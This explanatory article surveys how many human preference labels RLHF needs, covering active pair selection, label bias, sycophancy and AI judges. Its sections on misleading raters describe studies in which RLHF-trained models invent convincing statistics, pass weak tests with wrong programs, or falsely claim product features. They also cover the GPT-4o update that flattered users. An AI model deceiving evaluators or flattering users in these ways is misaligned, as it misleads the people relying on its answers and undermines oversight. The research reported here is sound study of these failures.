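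In other ways the simulated judge made learning easier. Its choices followed exactly the formula that the learning algorithm assumes, and its standards never drifted. It also scored the finished policies, so a policy that learned to exploit a quirk of the judge would have had a higher win rate. Disagreement among real people might not be a serious problem, since the heads could learn to agree on a prediction near 50% and the program would move on to other pairs. Careless answers from people who find the selected pairs confusing would be harder to deal with.

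The gain also depends on the baseline. Offline RLHF was the weakest of the four methods, and a developer who already retrains periodically would save less. The team developed all four by trial and error, so the gain also depends on how well they tuned the offline version.

No replication with human labellers seems to have appeared by October 2026. Outsiders would have trouble attempting one, because the prompts come from an internal collection and Asghari and colleagues say they don't intend to give enough detail to reproduce the results. Using human labellers is also difficult in practice, because 20,000 choices in batches of 64 mean more than 300 updates, and labellers would have to either wait for each update or work on pairs from a slightly outdated policy.

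### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need only a million choices to match a billion offline ones. They fitted a curve of this form to the win rates of each method, where n is the number of choices:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

At n = a, the win rate is 50%, which means the model is equal to the starting model. Each doubling of n multiplies the remaining losses by 2^(−b), so the win rate rises faster when b is larger. The paper doesn't give the fitted values of a and b, but the ratio between the two methods' b values can be calculated from the published gains. If a 50-fold increase in choices, from 20,000 to 1 million, raises the saving from 10-fold to 1,000-fold, b must be about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline RLHF.

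The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. With the measured tenfold saving at 20,000 choices held fixed, a ratio of 1.9 would give a 340-fold saving at a million choices, and a ratio of 2.5 would give about 3,500-fold. The projected thousandfold saving also depends on the offline curve holding for 5,000 times as many choices as were collected in the experiment, which is untested. The formula also assumes that both methods eventually reach a 100% win rate. If offline RLHF levels off before that, as the flat curves in other experiments suggest it may, it might never match the better method, however many choices it used.

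### Other attempts to choose better questions

A tenfold saving is large for this field. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work at two- to fivefold, on a narrower range of prompts. Some of the same researchers had already used uncertainty estimates to pick questions in 2024. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, by Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, reported high performance with far fewer queries. In that work, they trained only the reward model and kept the language model fixed.

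*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) adapts the Swiss tournament used in chess, where each player meets opponents with similar scores. Its method, Swiss InfoGain, chooses pairs of items that maximize p(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that the first item wins. On average, the method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons to rank 100 items, while random pairs with a Bradley-Terry fit needed more than 17,500 to do better.

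That is about a sevenfold reduction in comparisons, but the task was very different from training a language assistant. The items were 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve, and a formula produced the comparisons. A list of 100 items has only 4,950 pairs, so the random method had to compare each pair about 3.5 times on average. A language assistant keeps writing new responses, so its reward model has to generalise to responses that nobody has compared. The rule p(1 − p) also favours close calls, whether or not more data could settle them. This makes sense for ranking a short list, where neighbouring items are the hardest to order, but it can waste questions on responses that people like equally.

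Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) took almost the opposite approach in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, looking for pairs of responses that might differ greatly in quality. For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 language models and used an ensemble to estimate each response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate. One of their rules picked the pair in which the first response had the highest plausible chance of beating the second. Another drew a random reward for each response from its plausible range and paired the highest with the lowest. An AI judge then compared the two responses. Models trained on the resulting datasets were as good as or better than those trained on data from fixed selection rules, with as little as a sixth of the data. Both rules also outperformed one that picked the most uncertain pair.

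This seems to contradict Asghari and colleagues, who picked pairs purely by uncertainty. A likely explanation is that the two teams use the pairs differently. Melikidze and colleagues trained their assistants with direct preference optimization, in which the policy learns from the compared responses themselves, so a clear contrast between good and bad responses helps. Asghari and colleagues use the judged pairs mainly to improve the reward model, which they then use to find high-contrast pairs for the policy. But this can't be the full explanation, because large gaps also helped Melikidze and colleagues train better reward models.

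Choosing which pairs to label does not always help. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters using an online form of direct preference optimization. They compared random pairs with a method that first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses vary most, then the pairs with the largest gap in the policy's own implied reward. The selected pairs brought negligible gains in win rate, and with GPT-5-mini as the judge they did worse than random ones. Each cycle also took about 20 times as long. A developer paying a dollar per label might accept that delay, but only if selection improved the results.

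Selection did help one small model, Gemma-2B, keep its scores on standard benchmarks when trained on harmlessness data. With random pairs, it lost an average of 9.6 points because some runs collapsed completely. With selected pairs, it lost nothing, but the win rates didn't improve meaningfully.

| Study | Who or what answered | What the answers trained | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | A large reward model | A 9-billion-parameter assistant | More than tenfold, against offline RLHF |
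| Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos | A formula | A ranking of 100 items | About sevenfold, against random pairs |
| Melikidze and colleagues | An AI judge | Reward models and assistants | Up to sixfold, against fixed rules |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 models | Assistants of up to 7 billion parameters | No consistent saving, against random pairs |

The failure in the last row doesn't refute the success in the first. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, and neither of its two measures shows how much the algorithm still has to learn about people's preferences. A policy can write very different answers to a prompt even when it is clear which ones people would like. But the result shows that active learning doesn't guarantee an improvement, and that every such comparison should include random selection.

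### The uncertainty that matters

Many theoretical methods for online RLHF are optimistic, meaning they favour responses that might be very good. Optimism works well in ordinary reinforcement learning because trying an uncertain option reveals its reward. A comparison reveals only the difference between two rewards, and Li and Yan (2025) prove in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that optimistic methods can then perform very badly.

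Their example has three possible responses. The first has a reward of 1 and the other two have 0, but the algorithm isn't given these rewards and uses the first response as its standard of comparison. If the first response hasn't come up yet, the algorithm's estimates of how the other two compare with it are very uncertain, so it tries those two. A person then compares them with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the first. The uncertainty remains, so the algorithm keeps trying the same two.

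There is at least a 16% chance that this goes on for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest possible reward and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If r_max is 1 and β is 0.05, that is about 240 million comparisons.

Li and Yan show that comparing each new response with one from the starting model also fails when the starting model is poor, because the new response wins nearly every time and the answers carry almost no information. Their algorithm instead compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Both policies improve during training, so the comparisons stay close enough to be informative.

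For this method they prove that the total shortfall from the best policy over T comparisons grows in proportion to T^((β+1)/(β+2)), ignoring other factors. When β is close to zero, halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many comparisons. The proof assumes a fixed list of possible responses and no prompts, and the bound grows at least with the square of the list's length. A language model can write far too many different responses for the bound to predict how many labels an assistant needs, so the result is more useful as a guide to which responses to pair.

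*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses the same pairing of new and previous policies for sequences of actions, such as a robot's movements. A second version of the algorithm collects a batch of candidate pairs and picks those that together narrow down the reward estimate most. Several people can then label the chosen pairs at the same time, which would reduce how long labellers wait for the next update.

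### What pretraining supplies

The 20,000 choices hold at most one bit each, or 2.5 kilobytes in total. They could have such a large effect only because pretraining had already taught the model nearly everything it needed, including grammar, facts and what a helpful answer usually looks like. The choices mainly had to convey which of the model's existing abilities people prefer to see.

Pretraining also makes the reward model more efficient. Asghari and colleagues built theirs from the same pretrained language model as the policy, and only the heads started from random weights. A reward model without pretraining would first have to use human choices to learn that "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." mean the same thing. A pretrained one can apply what it learns from one choice to many other responses with a similar meaning.

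Oh and colleagues think this also explains why random pairs did so well in their experiments. If a model needs only a little steering, almost any sample of its own responses contains enough information to steer it. They didn't test this explanation directly, which would require comparing versions of one model with different amounts of pretraining. Their results fit it loosely. Selection did the most to prevent collapse in Gemma-2B and much less in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, which they regard as stronger, but these models also differ in other ways.

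If the explanation is right, careful selection should help most where the model has learned least from pretraining. Melikidze and colleagues say human annotation is especially expensive for specialist subjects and languages with little written material. Language models also see little training text in these areas, but none of the four studies in the table tested whether selection helps more there.

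### Questions from a learned world

A self-driving car can't drive into a wall just to show a labeller what that looks like. One solution is to train a world model, a simulator learned from recordings, and have people judge behaviour inside it. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) tried this with a car-racing video game. Unlike the four studies in the table, it used real human answers.

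They recorded 600 drives in the game and trained a world model to predict the next image from the driver's actions. A person then drove inside the world model for about five minutes, deliberately leaving the road at times. A program cut these drives into short clips and showed them in pairs. For each pair, the labeller said whether each clip was safe and, if both were, which was better. They trained a reward model on the answers. To drive in the real game, the car simulated many sequences of actions in the world model, carried out the start of the sequence with the highest predicted reward, and planned again.

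The safety questions, which the researchers call justifications, change the reward model's training target. If one clip is safe and the other isn't, the target probability for the safe one is 100%. If both are safe, the target for the better one is only 75%, which a score gap of 1.1 is enough to meet. A target of 100% keeps pushing the scores apart, so safety comes to outweigh speed.

The best model needed 500 of these questions, which took an average of 7.9 seconds each, or about 66 minutes in total. An earlier method, ReQueST, used optimisation to generate informative clips in the world model and asked for a label on each step. It needed 3,675 labels, which took 102 minutes, plus 242 minutes of waiting while the computer generated the clips. The newer method replaced that wait with five minutes of human driving. The human drives also seemed to produce a better policy than the optimised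 clips with the same type of label, but the difference over ten test drives was not conclusive (p = 0.06).

Asking about safety significantly reduced the time the car spent on the grass, compared with plain preferences. But the car collected less reward than with preferences that allowed ties, because it slowed down in the bends. Training caused no new accidents in the real game, whereas a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm with access to the true score spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while it learned.

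The number of comparisons was not unusually small, since Christiano and colleagues had used 700 for each of their simulated robots. The world model saved waiting time and dangerous practice, but it needed recorded experience. If the 600 recorded drives took half a minute each, like those in the world model, they add up to five hours of driving, and some had to include mistakes. When the researchers cut the recordings to 25, performance fell only moderately, but with 10 the car could barely drive. The world model's errors also wasted human effort. Two labellers both skipped 172 of 600 questions, in some cases because the clips showed things that could not happen in the game.

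Among the questions that both labellers answered, they disagreed on about 2% of those that involved danger and about 23% of the others. To see how much such errors matter, Kazantzidis and colleagues changed some of the answers at random. The car trained with safety questions drove only slightly worse when 60% of the answers were changed on pairs where both clips were safe. On pairs where at least one clip was unsafe, it withstood up to about 10% wrong answers, but its driving broke down beyond 15%.

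## When do human judgements mislead, however many there are?

Kazantzidis and colleagues added random errors to their driving labels, so the errors favoured no particular kind of driving. But people's real mistakes often favour one kind of answer. If most labellers mistake a confident tone for knowledge, they will keep preferring confident wrong answers, and a more efficient algorithm will only learn that preference from fewer labels.

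### When more labels stop helping

Suppose that many people compare the same two responses, and that in the long run a share p of them picks A. If nobody made mistakes, the share would differ from p by some amount b, which is the bias. A developer who collects n labels and uses the share of votes for A as an estimate will have, on average, a squared error of

error² = b² + p(1 − p)/n

The last term is the variance, which comes from the luck of who happened to answer. It shrinks as n grows, but the bias term doesn't contain n at all. The two are equal when

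n = p(1 − p)/b²

If p is 60%, this break-even count is 96 labels for a bias of 5 percentage points and 600 for a bias of 2 points. With a 5-point bias, 96 labels leave a typical error of 7.1 points. Ten times as many labels reduce it to 5.2 points, and no number of labels would reduce it below 5.

Bias is worst when it changes which response wins, because collecting more labels then makes the wrong verdict more likely. Suppose 48% of people would pick A if they judged correctly, but a shared mistake raises this to 53%. The majority then favours A about 73% of the time with 101 labels, and about 97% of the time with 1,001.

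Hardly anyone collects 96 labels on one pair of responses, but a reward model pools labels from many pairs that differ in the same way. If 1% of 100,000 comparisons set a flattering response against a blunt one, the reward model gets 1,000 examples of how labellers treat flattery.

The project lead of WebGPT, OpenAI's question-answering model, argued in December 2022 that sample efficiency was a problem at the time but that label quality mattered more in the long run. The lead thought a hundred times more human feedback would probably be plenty to teach the models of the day to express uncertainty well. The lead found biased labels scarier because a model with too few labels falls back on imitating its pretraining text, whereas biased labels teach it to do the wrong thing systematically, such as deceiving its evaluators.

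Bias can come from ordinary carelessness as well as from hard questions. *How much alignment data will we need in the long run* warns that carrying out a good method carelessly could be as bad as not using it. UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgements, had a scoring bug that nobody found until months after its release. Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

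Wu also tested how much it matters which labels are wrong, by training reward models on Anthropic's comparisons with 30% of the labels swapped. The models kept most of the learned difference between good and bad responses when the swapped pairs were those with the largest gaps in score, but lost nearly all of it when they were the closest pairs. Real labellers probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs too, but the experiment shows the worst case, because Wu reversed every one of those labels and real labellers would get many of them right.

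### Answers that raters can't check

A shared mistake is especially likely when people can't tell whether an answer is right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this with two tasks that have known answers. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to test it. The researchers compared the ratings before and after RLHF:

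| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, public votes on chatbot responses | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, people's judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

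The share of correct answers barely improved in any of the three. In the first, it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025).

Raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and ran slightly more tests. But the model had learned to invent convincing statistics and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs had also become harder to read, so raters relied on three to five tests of their own. Wrong programs often passed all of them.

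People can usually spot ordinary over-optimisation of a reward model by reading the responses, but here the raters were fooled as well. When Wen and colleagues instead used the known answers as the reward, the model answered correctly more often and misled people far less often, so the training signal was at fault, not the algorithm.

The time limit made the reading task very hard. The passages averaged roughly 3,700 words (about 5,000 tokens), which takes most people around a quarter of an hour to read. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters. For programming, the training reward did not come from people. The researchers had noticed that raters mostly ran a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest. That part of the study shows what happens when a model trains against people's checking habits.

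In a later study, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested shopping assistants that knew more about the products than the customer did. The customer asked for a feature but could see only the prices. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left the question open. Training a model with 8 billion parameters for user satisfaction made it more likely to claim that the product had the feature. When the feature was absent, the rate of such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%, and when the information was missing, it rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

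Before training, the assistant's information supported 73% of its claims that a product had the feature. After training, it supported only 39%. An assistant that always said yes would have reached 33%, because the three kinds of case were equally common, so a customer could learn little from the trained assistant's claims. When Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the products, its answers suggested that it still had the right information but no longer reported it reliably.

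### How a small bias grows

Customers and raters can also reward sycophancy, where a model agrees with them when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses what happens with unlimited labels, so that random error has no effect.

Take prompts in which the user states a false belief, and suppose that labellers prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this into a score gap of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.2. If all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another, training changes the odds as follows:

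new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(gap/β)

β is again the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of agreeing by 7.4, so a model that agreed with 20% of false beliefs before training would agree with 65% afterwards. A slight preference among labellers can therefore become a strong tendency in the policy, and collecting more labels would only give a more precise estimate of the labellers' 55% preference.

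Shapira and colleagues then looked for such gaps in public reward models. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30 to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The study measured reward models, not labellers, so we can only infer how much of the gap comes from people's choices.

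### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The company had plenty of feedback, but the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

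ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If only one in 10,000 of them had rated a response, there would have been 50,000 ratings a week. That is about five times the break-even count of 9,600 for a bias as small as half a point.

The tests before launch missed the problem partly because they used the same kind of signal. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users, and their ratings, choices between responses and product usage suggested that they liked it. The company's other evaluations also looked good, but none of those used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

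It is unclear how much of the damage the ratings caused. The update combined several changes, including one to how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish a test with only the ratings removed.

### Preferences and mistakes can look identical

It can be hard for a developer to correct for mistaken judgements, because a mistake can look the same as a real preference in the data. A labeller who picks the longer of two answers may want more detail or may have mistaken length for quality, and the click is the same in both cases.

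Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is very general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour, including any biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour whatsoever, at least three absurd explanations fit perfectly:

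| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what they did | Perfectly rationally |
| The opposite of what they did | As badly as possible |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed habits that ignore what they want |

More observations can't rule any of these out, because all three predict the same behaviour in every situation. A system that picks the wrong one may pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

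Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Running the shortest program that fits the behaviour reproduces it, and a few more lines of code turn the behaviour into any row of the table. Each absurd explanation is therefore nearly as short as the shortest one possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in the true explanation also gives a false explanation of almost the same length.

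A realistic account of a person is probably much longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts, for example why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic account is longer and support this with informal arguments. The proof about short programs assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

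One objection is that people infer each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions define what counts as a sensible choice. They hope that a few of them will be enough to infer the rest from data.

RLHF already makes such an assumption. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make fewer mistakes when the difference between options is larger, and have no systematic bias. Under this assumption, every shared mistake counts as a preference. Wen and colleagues instead assumed that people judge better with more time. The known answers for their reading task came from three to five people working without a time limit. That assumption seems safe for questions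 about a passage, but less so for matters of taste, where a person's first reaction may be what they care about.

People may not have a settled preference to find. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the screen secretly showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they missed 91% of these swaps. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other, factually wrong answer as "specific and accurate". This doesn't prove that the original choices were bad, since nobody swaps the responses in normal labelling and the participants no longer had both in view. More worryingly, the participants agreed with the labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56.1% of the time. If they and the original labellers were equally accurate and erred independently, each group picked the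 better response about 67% of the time.

### Pooled labels that fit nobody

Low agreement can also mean that people want different things. Suppose three labellers judge answers by length, tone and whether they contain examples. Ana wants long, formal answers without examples. Ben wants long, casual answers with examples, and Carla wants short, formal ones with examples. Two of the three prefer long answers, two prefer formal ones and two prefer examples. A reward model that adds up the features would rate a long, formal answer with examples highest, though none of the three would have chosen it.

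In that case, the result is at least a fair compromise. Pooling does more harm when some people care much more than others. If 60% of people slightly prefer an answer with a joke in it and 40% find the joke offensive, the joking answer gets the higher score, because comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how strongly. More labels from the same population would only make the 60% estimate more precise.

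Such disagreement is common. Wu cites research that found that preferences diverged in over 30% of examples, because of systematic factors rather than random noise. Liang and colleagues asked people to spot misleading language in assistants' answers, and their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A majority vote still produced a label for each answer, but that label is a poor guide to what any one rater thought.

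Asking the same people again would help to distinguish differences in taste from noise. If two labellers disagree but each gives the same answer a week later, more labels won't resolve the disagreement. A developer could instead train separate reward models for different groups or let users choose. OpenAI conceded after the GPT-4o episode that a single default can't suit 500 million people, and said it was working on a choice of several personalities. But people can also repeat a mistake, so consistency alone doesn't prove that a preference is genuine.

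### Better judgements

The error formula can help to decide whether expert raters are worth their price. Assume that experts cost ten times as much as crowdworkers but have a bias of 2 points instead of 5, and that p is again 60%:

| Budget | Typical error with crowdworkers | Typical error with experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 crowd labels or 100 expert labels | 5.2 points | 5.3 points |
| 10,000 crowd labels or 1,000 expert labels | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |

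Experts and the crowd have the same error at the smaller budget, but at the larger one the experts' error is half the crowd's. Developers can also use experts to measure the crowd's bias. They would need about 400 expert judgements to detect a gap of 5 points between the two groups, and about 2,400 to detect a gap of 2 points.

Real experts may not be that much less biased. Wen and colleagues recruited experienced readers and programmers and paid them more for correct verdicts, but RLHF still made them easier to mislead. The study didn't vary the raters' skill or time, so it can't show which would have helped more. Some GPT-4o testers noticed something that ordinary users' ratings hadn't shown, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

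Another approach is to help raters check answers. The white lines that OpenAI added to the robot's scene helped raters judge depth. For language models, Wen and colleagues list several kinds of AI assistance, including programs that write test cases, models that criticise an answer and models that debate each other. In 2024, they found that researchers had rarely tested these on subtle, misleading errors. They also tried a detector that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the errors that RLHF produced.

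Written principles specify what raters should reward. For example, Christiano and colleagues asked labellers to prefer clips of the robot standing upright. Shapira and colleagues think their results support supervision by explicit rules, though they didn't test it. Someone also has to check that the model follows the principles. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written guide to model behaviour, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update.

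When developers know how raters are biased, they can correct the reward for it. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which accounts only for random mistakes. Shapira and colleagues instead subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. They prove that the right amount keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level while changing the rest of the policy as little as possible. They didn't train a model this way, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar penalty when choosing the best of several answers. The method depends on a program that recognises agreement, and a policy trained against it may learn to agree in ways the program doesn't detect.

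## Can a model stand in for the human judge?

A language model can do all of a human judge's work, whereas a program that detects agreement with a user's false belief does only a small part of it. The model picks the better of two responses to a prompt, and developers can train on its choices as they would on people's. This method is called AI feedback. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers first used it for comparisons, and later also for evaluating models and for scoring answers against written rubrics where no program can check them.

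In the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), using a model as the judge means replacing the probability that a person prefers response A with the probability that the model does. How much is lost depends on how far apart the two probabilities are and whether the differences favour one kind of answer.

### How a model labels a pair

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical procedure. Researchers at Google gave a language model instructions, a text and two candidate responses numbered 1 and 2. The model first wrote out its reasons for preferring one. The researchers then added those reasons to the prompt and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to "1" and "2" as the next word. Models, especially small ones, tend to favour a response because of its position, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged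 the results. The label might be 60% for the first response and 40% for the second.

A model's percentage label can hold more information than a person's choice, which records only the winner, but the procedure doesn't check the percentage against human judgments.

Developers usually train a reward model on these labels. Lee and colleagues also tried skipping the reward model and having the judge rate each new response from 1 to 10 during training. The judge rates the policy's latest responses directly, so it can't go out of date as a reward model can.

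### Early results with human raters

The best-known early use of AI feedback gave the judge written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with an Anthropic assistant trained on human labels for helpfulness only, and prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful answers. When a prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the assistant recommended an app. The researchers told it to identify the harm in its answer, and it named the invasion of privacy. They then told it to rewrite the answer, and it advised against the idea. They repeated this critique and revision several times per prompt, drawing a principle at random each time, and trained a model on the final versions.

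In the second stage, that model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a language model answered a multiple-choice question about which response better satisfied one of about ten principles. These AI comparisons replaced all the human labels for harmlessness. The researchers mixed the AI comparisons with human comparisons about helpfulness, trained one reward model on the mixture and used it to train the policy.

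Crowdworkers judged the result less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for both qualities. However, the experiment changed the instructions as well as the judge. The crowdworkers who supplied the earlier harmlessness labels had rewarded evasive answers, while those who rated the finished assistants were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. New human labels collected under the second instruction might have worked just as well, but people would have had to label the data again. A developer who uses AI feedback can edit a principle and relabel everything by machine.

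Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They trained one reward model on human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs of responses, then trained a policy against each. People rated the results:

| Task and measure | Starting model | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
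| Replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

When raters compared the two policies directly, they chose the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies, which is no detectable difference. The researchers estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Both policies wrote longer responses than the starting model, which raters may have liked, but both still beat it after a correction for length. Combining AI and human labels did not improve on human labels alone, though Lee and colleagues think other ways of combining them might.

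AlpacaFarm, which Dubois, Li and colleagues released in 2023, instead uses AI judges to let researchers compare training methods cheaply before they pay for human labels. The methods ranked in much the same order when models were trained on real human comparisons. A simulated judge can reproduce that ranking even if it labels many individual pairs differently from people.

### Where the judge's knowledge comes from

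An AI judge makes no new observations of people. Its labels depend only on its parameters, its prompt and random numbers, so even a million labels can't contain any information about human preferences that wasn't already in the parameters or the prompt.

But a model's parameters already hold a lot of information about what people prefer. Pretraining text is full of people praising, correcting and complaining about one another's writing, and developers usually add human demonstrations or comparisons afterwards. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues tested language models as judges on 438 comparisons that their group had written to cover helpfulness, honesty and harm. Large models that reasoned before choosing did nearly as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, so ten principles can replace many labels.

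Labelling then applies this knowledge to new cases. Lee and colleagues describe training a reward model on AI labels as distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a large one. Their main judge was much larger than the policy. But when they used a judge of the policy's own size for summaries, raters still preferred the trained policy to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the judge was large. For helpful replies, the starting model itself was the judge and rated replies directly from 1 to 10. The trained policy won 66% of the time.

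A model can improve by judging its own responses, probably because judging is easier than writing, as in RLHF generally. If a model writes both good and bad responses and can distinguish between them, it can learn to write more of the good ones. This improvement should stop once the model can no longer distinguish between them or starts rating the worse ones higher.

### People and models labelling together

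*Skywork-Reward-V2*, an open project, provides the most detailed public evidence on dividing the labelling between people and models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets, many with AI labels, and ended up with 26 million they trusted.

People checked a small "gold" set of pairs. They could use search engines, run code and consult AI assistants, but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models labelled a larger "silver" set, guided by similar gold examples in their prompts. The team trained a reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold one. For every gold pair it got wrong, a program fetched up to eight similar pairs for the language models to label next. For pairs it got right, the number fell as its confidence rose, to four at 60% and one at 90%. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The reward models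 and language models then checked the remaining tens of millions without further human help.

A 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the resulting data beat the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters, on five of seven benchmarks. Checking the labels was essential. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million pairs with unchecked labels did not improve on the starting reward model.

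To see who contributed what, Liu and colleagues repeated the first round with parts of the process missing. Labels from language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human labelling raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar gold examples made their labels better by 0.9 points. A separate test varied what the human labellers had to work with:

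| What the human labellers had | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 points |
| Also AI-written notes on what a good answer needs | 1.1 points |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict procedure | 3.2 points |

The three groups of pairs in this test differed by up to 0.6 points at the start, so the gain of 0.4 may not be real. People who only read the two responses were hardly more useful than the language models. Most of their advantage appeared when they could look up facts and run code, and so add information that was in neither response. A language model with the same tools might have closed some of the gap. The team also suspects that its AI judges were too weak, and stronger ones have appeared since.

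If people can label only some items, we have to choose which ones. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) considers this problem for surveys. A language model may predict quite well who would pay $4 more for an oat-milk latte, but give uniform or misleading answers on whether to ban gas stoves. More people should then answer the question about stoves. The number of people to ask should depend on how much one more human answer would improve the estimate, which can't be judged from the model's accuracy alone. The improvement depends on how human and model answers vary together, which is unknown until some people have answered.

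### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

The correlation between human and AI scores also limits how much a few human labels can correct many AI ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) derived this limit for evaluating models in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often an assistant answers correctly. An AI judge checks 100,000 answers and approves 80% of them. People check another 500 and approve 71%, while the judge approves 78% of the same 500. The judge was 7 points too generous there, so the developer subtracts 7 from 80 and gets 73%. In general:

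estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human score − judge's score) on the small set

This method is called prediction-powered inference. Its estimate is correct on average, no matter how biased the judge is. The large set removes almost all the sampling error from the first term, but the correction still depends on only 500 human checks.

A refined version gives the judge's scores less weight when they are less informative. With unlimited AI labels, its estimate is as precise as one from

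1 / (1 − r²)

times as many human labels alone. Here r is the correlation between the human and AI scores, which is 1 if they always rise and fall together and 0 if one gives no clue to the other. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with yes-or-no scores, provided that the human-checked answers are a random sample and the method doesn't use the content of the prompts.

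| Correlation r | Each human label is worth | Human labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 labels | 750 |
| 0.71 | 2 labels | about 500 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 labels | 190 |

### Why a judge no better than the model saves at most half

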